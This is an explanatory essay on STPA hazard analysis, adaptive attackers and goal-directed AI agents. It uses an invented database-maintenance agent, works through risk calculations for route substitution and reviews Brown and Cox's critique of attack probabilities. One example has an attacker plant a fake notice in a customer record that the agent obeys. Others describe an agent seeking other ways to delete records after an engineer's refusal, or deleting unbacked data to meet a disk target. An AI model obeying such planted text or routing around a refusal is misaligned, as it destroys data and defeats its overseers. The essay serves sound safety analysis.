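# Can hazard analysis ignore intent? STPA, adaptive attackers and goal-directed AI agents

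## How STPA finds unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use, ideally before anyone builds a system, to identify which of its commands could lead to harm and how each could come about. Its developers hold that the list of dangerous commands is the same whether the cause is an accident or an attack. Security engineers object that an attacker chooses among ways to cause harm and switches to another when one is blocked, and AI agents that pursue goals may do the same. This raises the question of how far engineers can take a hazard analysis without considering intent.

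### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s. In STAMP, a loss results from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, and a broken part is only one way control can be inadequate. Older methods, which suited machines made of valves and relays, treat an accident as a chain of events in which one part's failure causes the next until someone gets hurt.

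*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the working instructions for the method, and its examples show why people wanted a different model. In the two cases below, looking for a broken part would have explained little. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to signal touchdown, so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The sensors also produced false signals while the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The other case involved car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the devices, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

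### Losses, hazards and the worst case

The first step of STPA is to name the losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, such as deaths, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if they coincide with "worst-case environmental conditions". Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest town is. The plant's engineers may control neither, but they do control the release, so the release is the hazard and the wind is part of the environment.

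The phrase "worst-case" means that an analyst cannot strike out a hazard just because the wind usually blows out to sea. An unsafe command likewise stays on the list even if a safeguard (any technical or organisational measure that enforces a condition the system must keep to) is meant to prevent it, since in the worst case the safeguard does not work. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using words like "accidental" and "unintended" to describe a hazard, because the words are vague and not for security reasons. As a result, the description covers the system's state but not how the system got there.

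An invented example is small enough to work through in full. An AI agent maintains a company's customer database. It removes duplicate entries and the accounts of customers who have left. It can delete records by itself, but an engineer has to approve any deletion of more than 1,000 records. Every night a backup job copies the database and reports its status on a page that both the agent and the engineer can read. The company rents its storage, so disk failures are outside its control. The loss to prevent is the permanent loss of customer records that the company needs, and two hazards lead to it:

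- H-1: The system has deleted records that it cannot restore.
- H-2: The live database has had no usable backup for more than a day.

Neither H-1 nor H-2 is a loss yet. H-1 causes no harm if nobody asks for the deleted records. In the worst case, a customer whose account was closed by mistake calls the next morning and asks for them. H-2 becomes a loss when the disk under the live database fails.

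### Who commands what

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram showing which people or components command which others and what feedback comes back. Those with more authority sit higher on the page, so commands run down and feedback runs up. The diagram shows functional relationships rather than physical connections. A command arrow means only that the design provides a way to send that command. Later steps deal with commands that get lost or that the receiver ignores.

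In the database example, the engineer is at the top. She gives the agent its tasks, approves or refuses large deletions, and receives the agent's requests and reports. The agent is below her. It starts and stops delete jobs in the database, which returns record counts and error messages. The backup job is beside the agent. It commands the nightly copying and supplies the status page. The live database and the stored copies are at the bottom. The agent is both a controller (anything that issues commands to some process) and something that takes commands from a person. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems in general have this double role.

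Every controller has a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the process it commands. Leveson and Thomas use "beliefs" for both brake computers and pilots, so the word need not imply a mind. Each controller also has a control algorithm, the rule or habit that picks a command based on those beliefs. The database agent's process model covers which accounts are active, how full the storage is, and whether last night's backup worked. The status page is its only source of information about the backup.

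Leveson writes in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* that accidents involving software and people often happen when the process model is wrong. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) gives an example from the design of a system that copies road closures from outside providers onto Google Maps. The system compared each new snapshot of the closures with the previous one and sent only the differences to the map. If the command to close 25th Street was lost on the way, the next snapshot would still list the street as closed, so the comparison would find no difference and the system would never resend the command. In its process model, the map always matched the last snapshot, and no feedback from the map could correct this. The flaw was present even though every component worked as designed. Klein and colleagues say that their analysis found it before it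 caused an incident. By the company's own figures, this took 26 engineer-hours, whereas a fix in production would have taken months.

### The unsafe commands

In the third step, the analyst takes each command on the map and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. A command together with such a context is an unsafe control action. The definition includes the context because designers would never have included a command that was unsafe in every context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe: it is missing when needed; it is given when it does harm; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it goes on too long or stops too soon. The fourth applies only to commands that have a duration, such as the agent's delete command, which starts a job that may run for hours and that the agent can stop.

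| How the command is unsafe | The delete command in context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not start the delete job when the live database has outgrown the space available for its backup | H-2 |
| Given | The agent starts the delete job when no usable backup contains the current version of the selected records | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes duplicate entries before it has copied that day's new details from them into the entry that stays | H-1 |
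| Too long | The agent lets the delete job run on after a customer in the selection has come back and updated an account | H-1 |
| Too short | The agent stops the delete job while the database is still too large to back up | H-2 |

The entry for the missing command covers harm that arises indirectly. If duplicates aren't deleted, they pile up until the nightly backup no longer fits, and a day later the company's only up-to-date records are on a single rented disk.

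The STPA Handbook requires each entry in the table to give the true state of the system. "The agent deletes records when it wrongly believes that the backup is current" would be a mistake, because the wrong belief is a cause, and causes are identified in a later step. Klein and colleagues give an example of the distinction from their own work. "The engineer does not roll back the software while it is returning errors" is an unsafe control action. It becomes a loss scenario when the sentence also says that two teams share the on-call duty and the engineer thinks the other team has it tonight. Separating the two keeps the analysis organized and makes it possible to write the table without knowing anyone's motives.

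To get from an unsafe control action to a safety constraint, a condition the system must keep to, the analyst turns it round. The "given" row yields this one:

The agent must not delete a record unless a usable backup contains the record's current version.

The wording applies to each record, not just to the moment the job starts, so it also covers the duplicates and the customer who comes back halfway through. It does not specify how to enforce the condition. One could try a line in the agent's instructions or a check inside the database, but Leveson and Thomas want the choice left open at this stage so that nobody settles on a solution too early.

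### From the command to its causes

The analyst looks for causes only in the fourth step, by writing loss scenarios. A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the process. The analyst checks each part of the control loop. The controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive a bad order from a controller above it or have a wrong process model. The feedback may be wrong, late or missing. The command may never arrive, as when the agent cancels a delete job and the cancellation gets stuck behind other traffic. Or the command may arrive and the process respond badly, perhaps because the database is set to remove every record linked to the one the agent chose. For analysts who care about security, Leveson and Thomas add the question of whether an adversary could cause the same problem at each of these points.

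In an accidental scenario for the "given" row, Tuesday night's backup job waits behind a long accounting run and has still not started by Wednesday morning. The status page, as designed, shows the result of the last finished run, so it reads "complete", which refers to Monday night's backup. The agent takes it to mean Tuesday night's, selects 4,000 apparent duplicates and asks for approval. The engineer sees the same status and approves. Some of the 4,000 are accounts that returning customers opened on Tuesday, which resemble their old entries closely enough for the matching rule to flag them as duplicates. Those accounts are now gone from the live database, and no backup contains them. The system is in H-1, and a loss occurs when the first of those customers calls.

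The engineer's approval provided no second line of defence on this occasion, because her process model and the agent's came from the same out-of-date page. Putting a date on the status report would help more than asking her to be more careful.

In December 2024, engineers at Google described a similar case on a much larger scale, a 2021 outage that began with a tool for trimming unused computing quotas. The tool received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a smaller quota, as it was designed to do. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody did because it sent no notice of the pending change. The cut then took effect and the service went down. In STPA's terms, the system had been in a hazardous state for all those weeks, which left plenty of time to prevent the loss if someone had noticed.

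### What the list does not contain

An STPA analysis gives no probabilities, and Leveson says that predicting the likelihood of a loss is not the goal. One reason is that failure probabilities assume events that behave statistically, like the wear of a metal part, and software and people don't behave that way. Such estimates have also been wrong in practice. The maker of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries had expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson and Thomas add that they have seen project teams dismiss reasonable scenarios early on as extremely unlikely. Without likelihoods, however, the analysis lists the stale status page alongside far-fetched coincidences, with nothing to show which is more likely.

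The four steps also don't rank their results by urgency. Stakeholders can rank the losses, and every later item inherits the rank of the loss it traces back to. This helps an airline put deaths before delays, but it doesn't help with the database, where every row leads to the same loss. In practice, people add a ranking after the analysis. Klein and colleagues, for example, sort the possible fixes by effort and impact.

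Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe control action "provably complete". The claim does not extend to the entries an analyst writes under them, still less to the map from which the commands come. If the database agent also holds a password that lets it overwrite backup files, and nobody drew that arrow on the map, no row in the table will cover it. The scenario step is even looser. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) quotes a complaint that it "feels ad-hoc" compared with the tidy grammar of the previous step. Thomas responds with a more formal procedure, which he presents in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* as a way to make mathematical proofs of scenario coverage possible. Such a proof would presumably hold only for the system as modelled, so it would not account for the omitted password.

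An incomplete list of unsafe actions can still improve on the results of other methods. Leveson reports a trial on the design of a nuclear plant's safety system, in which expert teams applied older methods while two students spent two weeks on STPA. Afterwards the organisers revealed that a plant with that design had suffered a serious event, and only the STPA analysis had found the scenario. This is a single trial, reported by the method's inventor.

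### Attackers and agents, described by what they do

The dispute over intent needs two more terms, and it is easier to follow if both are defined by behavior. An adaptive attacker is a person or group that observes the safeguards and changes method in response. Malware that tries a fixed list of passwords and then stops is hostile but not adaptive, because it doesn't change its method in response to the safeguards.

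A goal-directed agent is a system that keeps working towards an outcome and tries other means when one is blocked. Having a goal is not enough, because in control theory every controller has one; the Google engineers list it first among the conditions for control. Their quota tool had a goal but pursued it by one fixed means, so it does not meet this definition. A system can meet the definition without being conscious, having bad intentions or malfunctioning. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

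Both definitions depend on what the agent does after a refusal. Suppose the engineer refuses a large deletion that would have freed space for the backup. If the agent logs the refusal and stops, it has behaved like the quota tool in this respect. If it looks for another way to free the space, it is goal-directed in the sense that matters here, even if its reasons are harmless.

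## The argument for leaving intent out

The argument for ignoring an agent's intent comes from computer security and is older than goal-directed AI agents. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, introduced STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA that covers attacks as well as accidents. Security analysts commonly treat the threat as the cause of a loss, whereas STPA-Sec examines how the system's structure allowed it to enter a vulnerable state that a threat could then exploit. Most of this analysis is intent-agnostic, meaning it does not distinguish between accidental, malicious and goal-driven causes of the same unsafe action. Young and Leveson, however, considered only accidents and attacks.

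### Losses before enemies

Safety engineers usually try to prevent losses from unintentional actions by benevolent people, while security engineers try to prevent losses from intentional actions by malevolent people. Young and Leveson accept that intent is the difference, but point out that the intent behind a loss may never be known. An analyst who starts with motives is therefore relying on the part of the problem she knows least about.

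An analyst who plans by threat also has to identify the likely attackers, with their motives, capabilities and targets, work out the route each would probably take, and put barriers across it. Threats are numerous and changing, while the losses that stakeholders will not accept are few and fairly stable. The owners of a nuclear plant, for example, want it to produce power and keep its radioactivity in, whether the danger is a saboteur or a worn valve. The analyst also has to rank the threats, and she may rank them wrongly. Young and Leveson doubt defenders' usual assumption that barriers built for the most capable attacker will stop weaker ones too. They argue that a mistake in the requirements or a careless procedure can let in an unsophisticated attacker whom nobody thought worth ranking.

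Another argument for leaving intent out is that an engineer can change the system but not the attacker. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) treats a mountain near an aircraft's route as outside the system, where the designer controls only how close the aircraft comes to it. The STPA Handbook treats the wind around a nuclear plant the same way. An attacker is also outside the system. Young and Leveson make the same point with the military distinction between tactics and strategy. They class guarding a network against intruders as tactics and keeping essential services running through a disruption as strategy, which they think security engineers neglect. Leveson was blunter in 2020, writing that it had proved virtually impossible to keep people out of systems connected to the outside world.

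Leaving intent out treats the attacker as one of the worst-case conditions, like wind or terrain. This standard is demanding in one respect, because the analyst has to assume that the attacker gets in. But unlike wind or terrain, an attacker may react when the pilot changes course.

The next premise is that an unsafe command looks the same whatever produced it. In most friendly-fire accidents, someone fires at an aircraft because he mistakes it for an enemy's. He may have lost the signal identifying it, or an enemy may have fed him a false one. The order to fire and the result are the same in both cases. Leveson makes the same point with Stuxnet, the malware that drove Iranian centrifuges too fast.

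Young and Leveson therefore conclude that security analysts should mainly ask how to control vulnerabilities. Closing off a vulnerable state stops both known and unknown threats, including insiders, who are already past the perimeter. Engineers also need less intelligence about enemies before they can begin. The conclusion holds only for the vulnerable states that analysts have found, and Young and Leveson say that nobody can prove such a list complete.

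### A brake failure with and without an enemy

Leveson's 2020 chapter uses an example to show how little work the security part adds. An aircraft's brake computer can brake automatically after touchdown, because the pilots may be busy then. One unsafe control action is that the computer does not brake during the landing roll although the pilots have armed it.

She begins with innocent causes. The speed reading may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, causing the computer to register the aircraft as stopped. The computer may also register the aircraft as still in the air if the wheels slide over a wet runway without turning fast enough, a filter delays the wheel-speed signal, a crosswind landing produces conflicting indications of ground contact, or a sensor fails.

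Analysts consider security only at this stage, by asking one more question: how could an adversary inject, fake, alter, intercept or read the information in these scenarios? They add the answers to the existing list. An adversary could send a false wheel-speed reading, delay the true one by flooding the system with traffic, block it, or cut the power to the sensors. Analysts ask the same question about commands. The brakes may ignore the computer because an earlier command put them into an alternate mode, and an adversary may have injected that command.

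Nearly every hostile cause here has an accidental counterpart. The flood of traffic corresponds to the slow filter, and the cut power corresponds to the failed sensor. This is a good reason to do one analysis instead of two, but the two causes in a pair may need different fixes. For example, shortening the filter delay fixes the slow filter but does nothing about the flood of traffic.

### What Young and Leveson concede

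Young and Leveson call adversary action a critical consideration and say outright that they are not proposing to ignore intent. They object to considering threats too early, because analysts who do so before they know which disruptions would do serious harm end up reacting to whatever the attackers do next. STPA-Sec therefore follows the ordinary safety analysis as far as the table of unsafe control actions, and analysts consider intentional actions only when they develop the loss scenarios. Young and Leveson also expect traditional security work to continue under this strategy. In 2014 they said that research still had to test whether the safety approach would transfer to security, and a comparison with red teams was planned for that spring.

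Leveson's own wording is stronger. She writes in the 2020 chapter that intentionality is "not very important" when analysing safety and security and preventing losses, and that it is irrelevant from a safety engineer's point of view when the consequences are the same. A chemical plant explosion does the same harm whether or not somebody intended it. In her slides on safety and cybersecurity, she says more cautiously that intent "usually doesn't matter in prevention". The claim that intent hardly matters for prevention goes much further than the modest proposal to add a few lines to a list of causes, and evidence for that proposal does not automatically support the larger claim.

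### One deletion with three origins

The database agent can show where the two differ. Suppose Tuesday night's backup again did not run, and on Wednesday morning the agent deletes 800 records, including accounts that customers opened on Tuesday. That is too few records to need the engineer's approval. The deletion could have happened in any of these ways.

The accidental version is the familiar one, in which the agent takes Monday night's "complete" for Tuesday's.

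In the hostile version, an outsider has opened a customer account and typed a fake company notice into its notes field, claiming that staff have checked last night's backup by hand and that the accounts listed below are test entries to be removed. The agent reads the notice while looking for duplicates and acts on it.

The remaining version contains no false information. The company has added a date to the status page, and the agent correctly reads that the last backup is Monday's. But the engineer has also given the agent a target of keeping a fifth of the disk free, and the disk is nearly full. Deleting the 800 records meets that target, and the agent's decision rule doesn't give the backup priority.

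| Origin | The agent's belief about Tuesday's backup | A repair aimed at this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated status page | It succeeded (false) | Put a date on the status |
| Planted text | It succeeded (false) | Stop the agent from acting on text in customer records |
| Target for free disk space | It has not run (true) | Have the agent check the backup before it pursues the target |

All three cases belong to the "given" row of the table of unsafe control actions, put the system into H-1 and violate the same safety constraint. But each repair in the last column addresses only its own case. For example, adding a date to the status page would not stop a forged notice, nor would it stop the agent with the disk target, which had already read the date.

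### Does intent divide security from safety?

Leveson's position depends partly on how she defines safety, as she admits. She writes that no definition is right or wrong, and that the sensible test is which one leads to the best solutions. She takes hers from the American defence industry after the Second World War. Safety is freedom from accidents, and an accident is any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, with stakeholders deciding what counts as a loss. Since the definition doesn't limit the causes, it includes security, and a vulnerability is much the same as a hazard.

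Leveson's chapter appeared in a collection edited by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, in which several other contributors use intent to separate safety from security, a distinction she rejects. Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers define security as the condition in which intentional negative effects on someone's objectives are unlikely. They picture each party's objectives as an arrow. When two arrows point more than 90 degrees apart, one party's success harms the other, and a safety issue becomes a security issue. They still count security as part of safety in the broad sense, so their disagreement with Leveson is smaller than it looks.

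Sissel Jore thinks intention alone is the wrong criterion for separating safety from security. Workers sometimes break rules on purpose, for instance by not wearing their safety equipment, but this remains a safety problem because they do not mean to hurt anyone. For Jore, a security problem requires malicious intent, in an actor who plans to cause harm. The agent with the disk target would therefore be a safety problem, because it deletes the records deliberately but losing customers' data is not part of its target. That classification seems reasonable, though it means that safety now includes a system that chooses how to reach its target.

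David Brooks and Michael Coole go furthest in separating safety from security. They compared what the two professions teach, using published bodies of knowledge for occupational health and safety and for corporate security. They found that safety staff manage hazards and security staff manage threats, meaning an adversary's purposive intent and capability, even though both professions teach risk management and appear to overlap a lot on paper. Safety controls deal mostly with human error and compliance with rules, while security controls rely mostly on physical barriers that deter and delay, technology that detects intruders, and people who respond. The comparison is good evidence that the two professions exist, but this is only a weak objection to Leveson, who already knows that and would like them to work differently.

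The practical conflicts between safety and security are more damaging to Leveson's argument, judged by her own test of what works. Paul Schulman has studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, and finds that they depend on sharing information widely between departments. Security requires them to restrict some of that information so that enemies inside or outside the organisation cannot learn from it. They also watch for early signs of trouble, which attackers, unlike worn equipment, hide or fake. Schulman nonetheless concludes that an organisation can manage safety and security in one framework, and that managing them separately could let each undermine the other. His chapter supports Leveson's case for joint management but contradicts her claim that intent is unimportant.

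Leveson cites about a hundred comparisons with current methods as evidence that her approach works better. The system-theoretic and integrated approaches came out ahead in all of them. She does not say how many tested a design against someone trying to defeat it, which would help show whether hazard analysis can ignore intent.

### Three meanings of "intent does not matter"

"Leaving intent out" can mean ignoring it when listing the unsafe control actions, when writing the loss scenarios, or when judging whether the safeguards suffice. Young and Leveson's premises support some of these omissions much more strongly than others.

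The argument for leaving intent out is strong when listing the unsafe control actions. The table has no place for a motive, and one row covers all three origins of the deletion in the same words. Young and Leveson make this claim without reservation.

This argument needs two qualifications, both about what the analyst does before writing the rows. Schulman notes that even a failed attack, or one on a minor target, can spread fear and provoke governments into angry decisions that sacrifice other things a society values. An accidental explosion at a chemical plant and a terrorist attack on it may therefore not involve the same losses. Stakeholders can add public fear or customers' loss of trust to the list of losses at the start, but somebody has to think about attackers to see the need. The control structure has a similar weakness. Years may pass without an accident involving the agent's password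 for the backup files, which the diagram omits, but a person who wants the records deleted will look for that kind of access.

Young and Leveson change only one step of STPA, the writing of loss scenarios, and they do not claim that intent is irrelevant there. Lost feedback and forged feedback are different causes of the same command, so the analyst has to write down both.

How much STPA helps an analyst find hostile scenarios is debatable. Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, object that it offers no guidance for finding intentional scenarios, which depend on the attacker's aims, capabilities and access points to the system. They add that STPA-Sec does not distinguish these scenarios from others, although they are central to security work. The first objection is a little harsh, since the STPA Handbook already told analysts to ask about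 adversaries at each point of the control loop, but that prompt falls well short of a procedure for working out what an adversary would do.

The prompt works reasonably well in the database case. An analyst who asks who could forge the information that reaches the agent will find the notes field, provided she has drawn customer records as something the agent reads and not only deletes. She will not find the disk-space target this way, because that scenario has no adversary. To find it, she has to ask the ordinary question of whether the controller follows a bad rule.

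**Judging whether the safeguards suffice.** The premises help least here. If intent is hard to know, the engineer's judgement becomes less certain, but intent is still relevant to it. Because she controls only her own system, she knows where to put a safeguard, but not how strong it has to be. If an accident and an attack produce the same command, a single safeguard must act on that command or its effects to stop both. Leveson's preferred remedy for the centrifuges, a mechanical speed limiter, does this. The three repairs in the table above do not, because each acts on a cause.

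Many ordinary safeguards also rest on assumptions about chance. Two wheel-speed sensors are better than one because they rarely both fail during the same landing, but an adversary who cuts the power to both removes that benefit. Blokland and Reniers argue more generally that unintentional events repeat and so yield statistics, while opponents keep inventing new tactics, which makes past data less useful for predicting what they will do. STPA avoids part of the problem by not calculating probabilities, but engineers who later decide that two sensors are enough still face it.

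Young and Leveson come close to claiming that intent is irrelevant to this judgement too. They write that the source of a disruption does not matter, and Leveson says of the centrifuges that the most effective controls are the same for a mistake and for sabotage. But she hedges elsewhere, writing "usually" and saying that adding hostile causes does not "necessarily" change how designers prevent the unsafe behaviour. They probably expect one set of safeguards to work against both mistakes and sabotage in most cases, which is a prediction about designs and does not follow from the method.

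Schulman describes a case in which the prediction failed. After September 11, 2001, airlines reinforced cockpit doors against terrorists among the passengers. On Germanwings Flight 9525, a suicidal co-pilot waited until the captain had stepped out, locked the reinforced door and flew the plane into a mountainside. An intent-agnostic list could well have included the dangerous state, in which one pilot is locked out and the other isn't flying the plane safely, because it also occurs when a co-pilot faints alone in the cockpit. A code that opens the door from the cabin would be enough if the co-pilot has fainted, but not if he wants to keep the captain out and can override the code. An engineer who never asks about intent has no reason to notice this difference.

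## How an adaptive attacker changes the routes to harm

Security engineers object that intent-agnostic analysis ignores the difference between a co-pilot who has fainted and one who wants to keep the captain out of the cockpit. An adaptive attacker studies the safeguards and targets the weakest, whereas a fault occurs regardless of them. For example, the disk under a customer database fails as often after the company improves its status page as before.

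A route is a sequence of events that can lead to a loss, and route substitution means switching to another route because the first has been blocked or become harder to use. Security engineers can accept Young and Leveson's point that one row of the table covers both an accident and an attack, but still object to how the analysis treats the safeguards that follow. When an engineer blocks a route, accidents on the other routes continue at the same rate, but attackers who would have used the blocked route switch to the others. The safeguard therefore prevents the accidents that would have happened on that route, but it may prevent few attacks. An analysis that doesn't separate accidents from attacks can't show the engineer this difference.

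### Murphy's computer and Satan's

*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham (1995), is an early statement of the objection. It concerns cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other or authorise a payment. Although a protocol may have only two to five messages, people kept finding serious errors in protocols long after they were published. One error went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, in a protocol that Needham had helped to design, for seventeen. Protocols are hard to get right because an opponent can alter messages at will. Anderson and Needham compare designing against him to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call this Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's, on which things merely go wrong. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security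 Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explained that reliable software has to survive random errors, while secure software has to survive somebody who keeps looking for new ways to make it fail.

A bank fraud shows how much an attacker can change the likelihood of a failure. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work at night while the mainframes were busy, so it encrypted each customer's PIN and stored it on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He taught others the method, and the bank eventually had to check every withdrawal online. This failure would hardly ever happen by chance. A worn strip might garble an account number, but the garbled number would have to belong to another customer, and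 the cardholder would have no reason to come back the next night. Anyone who ranked routes to harm by their accident record would have ranked this one last.

When a satellite television customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent the decoder an over-the-air command to disable the customer's card. Pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this command. In STPA's terms, a safe command failed to reach the process, which can also happen through bad reception. Repeating the command would deal with bad reception but not with the blocking chip. Anderson and Needham put the industry's losses from such attacks at hundreds of millions of pounds.

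They also report a finding that supports Leveson. In surveys of banking systems and electricity meters, the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management, and brilliant attacks on the encryption were rare. One prepaid meter system protected the value stored on a customer's token but not the tariff, so people could produce tokens that charged a fraction of a cent per unit and kept a meter running almost forever. An engineer could have found that flaw by examining the system, without profiling the thief, but she might not have thought to look because a legitimate token carries the right tariff.

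STPA already accounts for one part of the "Satan's computer" problem, the attacker who waits for the most inconvenient moment. Analysts assume worst-case conditions around every hazard, so this attacker adds no hazards to their list. But the assumption covers only the surroundings, such as the wind around the reactor. Engineers can't use it to judge how much a safeguard on one route helps while the other routes stay open.

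### Three routes to one deletion

A small calculation with the database agent makes the gap visible. All its figures are invented. The system can get into H-1, in which it has deleted records that it cannot restore, by three routes:

1. **False backup status.** The agent deletes records because it believes that last night's backup worked.
2. **Text in a customer record.** The agent takes a note in a customer's file for an instruction to delete.
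3. **The backup password.** The password that nobody drew on the control structure lets the agent overwrite the stored copies, and the records then disappear from the live database too.

Accidents happen on these three routes about once every 10, 50 and 1,000 years, respectively. An attacker succeeds with a probability of 0.6 on the first route and 0.5 on either of the others. The company installs a check on the backup status that cuts both the accident rate and the attacker's probability of success on the first route by 90%.

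For accidents, the total risk is roughly the sum of the frequencies, because the causes act independently. The check reduces the total from 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.121 a year to 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.031, a 74% reduction that few safeguards match.

An attacker with a single try takes the route most likely to succeed, so his chance of success is the largest of the three numbers, not their sum. Before the check, his chance was 0.6. The check lowers the first route's chance of success to 0.06, so he switches to one of the others and his chance becomes 0.5, a reduction of 17%.

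Some attackers can try all three routes, and they fail only if every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, such an attacker's chance of success is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.90 without the check and 1 − (0.94 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.77, with it, which is 15% lower.

The company might then carry on and put an equally good safeguard on the other routes.

| Routes with a 90% safeguard | Accidents per year | Success with one try | Success with a try on every route |
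|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Backup status | 0.031 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Backup status and customer text | 0.013 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.012 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Protecting the customer text more than halves the remaining accidents but does nothing to stop the attacker with one try, because he uses the password. Protecting the password cuts that attacker's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.06 but hardly changes the accident figure. An engineer who budgets by accident frequency would therefore protect the password last, if at all, and until then most of her spending would be wasted against this attacker.

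A safeguard loses value because the attacker switches routes, not because he is malicious. If he followed a fixed script that used only the false backup status, the first check would cut his chance of success from 0.6 to 0.06, the same 90% by which it cuts accidents on that route. An AI agent that changed routes to reach a target would have the same effect, even without any intent to cause harm.

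The model assumes that the attacker knows the best route, which an outsider may not. It treats the tries as independent, although a failed try may warn the engineer or teach the attacker something, and some safeguards fail together. It also assumes that attacks take no effort or resources, so the attacker never gives up. The accident column counts events per year, while the other two give chances of success once somebody has decided to attack. To add the columns up, the engineer would need to know how often somebody decides to attack.

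### The trouble with a fixed probability of attack

The obvious way to get the missing number is to ask experts for it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security took up probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear engineering, to decide which targets most needed protection. The usual formula was Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) argued that methods built on this formula have shortcomings that can keep them from directing money to where it would reduce risk most.

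Brown and Cox made the fuller criticism three years later in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argue that estimating the probability of an attack is fundamentally different from estimating the probability of an earthquake or a pump failure, because an attacker acts on what he knows, which may include the estimate. They were answering a group of risk analysts who had claimed there was no fundamental difference.

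Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He carries out the third, so the ranking is wrong because he saw it. A less confident attacker might trust the experts to know what works and choose the top attack, in which case the ranking would be accurate even if the experts had generated it at random. The estimates are the same in both cases, but the real risk depends on the attacker's decision rule, which the formula doesn't include.

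Secrecy would not solve the problem. In another of their examples, also with invented numbers, an attacker chooses between plan A, which both sides believe has a 0.3 probability of success, and plan B, which both put at 0.6. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which lowers its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which lowers each toll to 200,000. In the conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B because it is twice as likely to work, so the defender should put everything into stopping B.

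But the attacker may be able to find out whether B will work before he commits himself. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that he learns it will and goes ahead, and a 0.4 probability that he learns it won't and tries A instead. Heavy protection against B now saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Light protection against both saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000, where 0.3 is the probability that A succeeds. The conventional advice was wrong, even though no expert had made a bad estimate, because the experts had estimated what the attacker would do if he knew only what the defender knew.

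Brown and Cox also show when the conventional advice is right. If the attacker's research could only move B's chances to 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, B would remain the better plan whatever he learned. His choice would be predictable, and the defender should protect against B. This limits the objection, because an engineer can rely on a fixed guess about the attacker's route as long as one route is clearly best and will stay best. But her own safeguard may change which route is best.

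Records of past attacks can also mislead when they omit the attackers' skill. In a third invented example, the defender has data on about 2,100 attacks of two types. Type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B 11%, so type A looks like the one to defend against. But the defender doesn't know that the attackers have an elite group and an ordinary one, or that the elite group has nearly always used type A.

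| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group succeeds about twice as often with type B, so if the defender strengthens the defences against type A and pushes both groups towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The defender mistook an accurate record of who had used which method for a measure of how hard each method was. In a later exchange, Brown and Cox added that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be worse than useless if the terrorists know things the analysts do not.

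Brown and Cox recommend that the defender consider every probability that the attacker's possible knowledge could produce, rather than look for the one correct probability, and choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. They would also rather spend money on systems that keep working or recover quickly than on guessing where the next attack will come. Leveson also distrusts such probabilities and would agree with much of this. But she relies on a study of the system in their place, whereas Brown and Cox insist that the defender also work out what the attacker might know and do.

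### Working backwards from the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis is a formal method that takes the side of one party, usually the defender, and treats the opponent's action as the result of a decision that party can model but not observe. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) presents it as an alternative to game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, even though adversaries tend to hide them.

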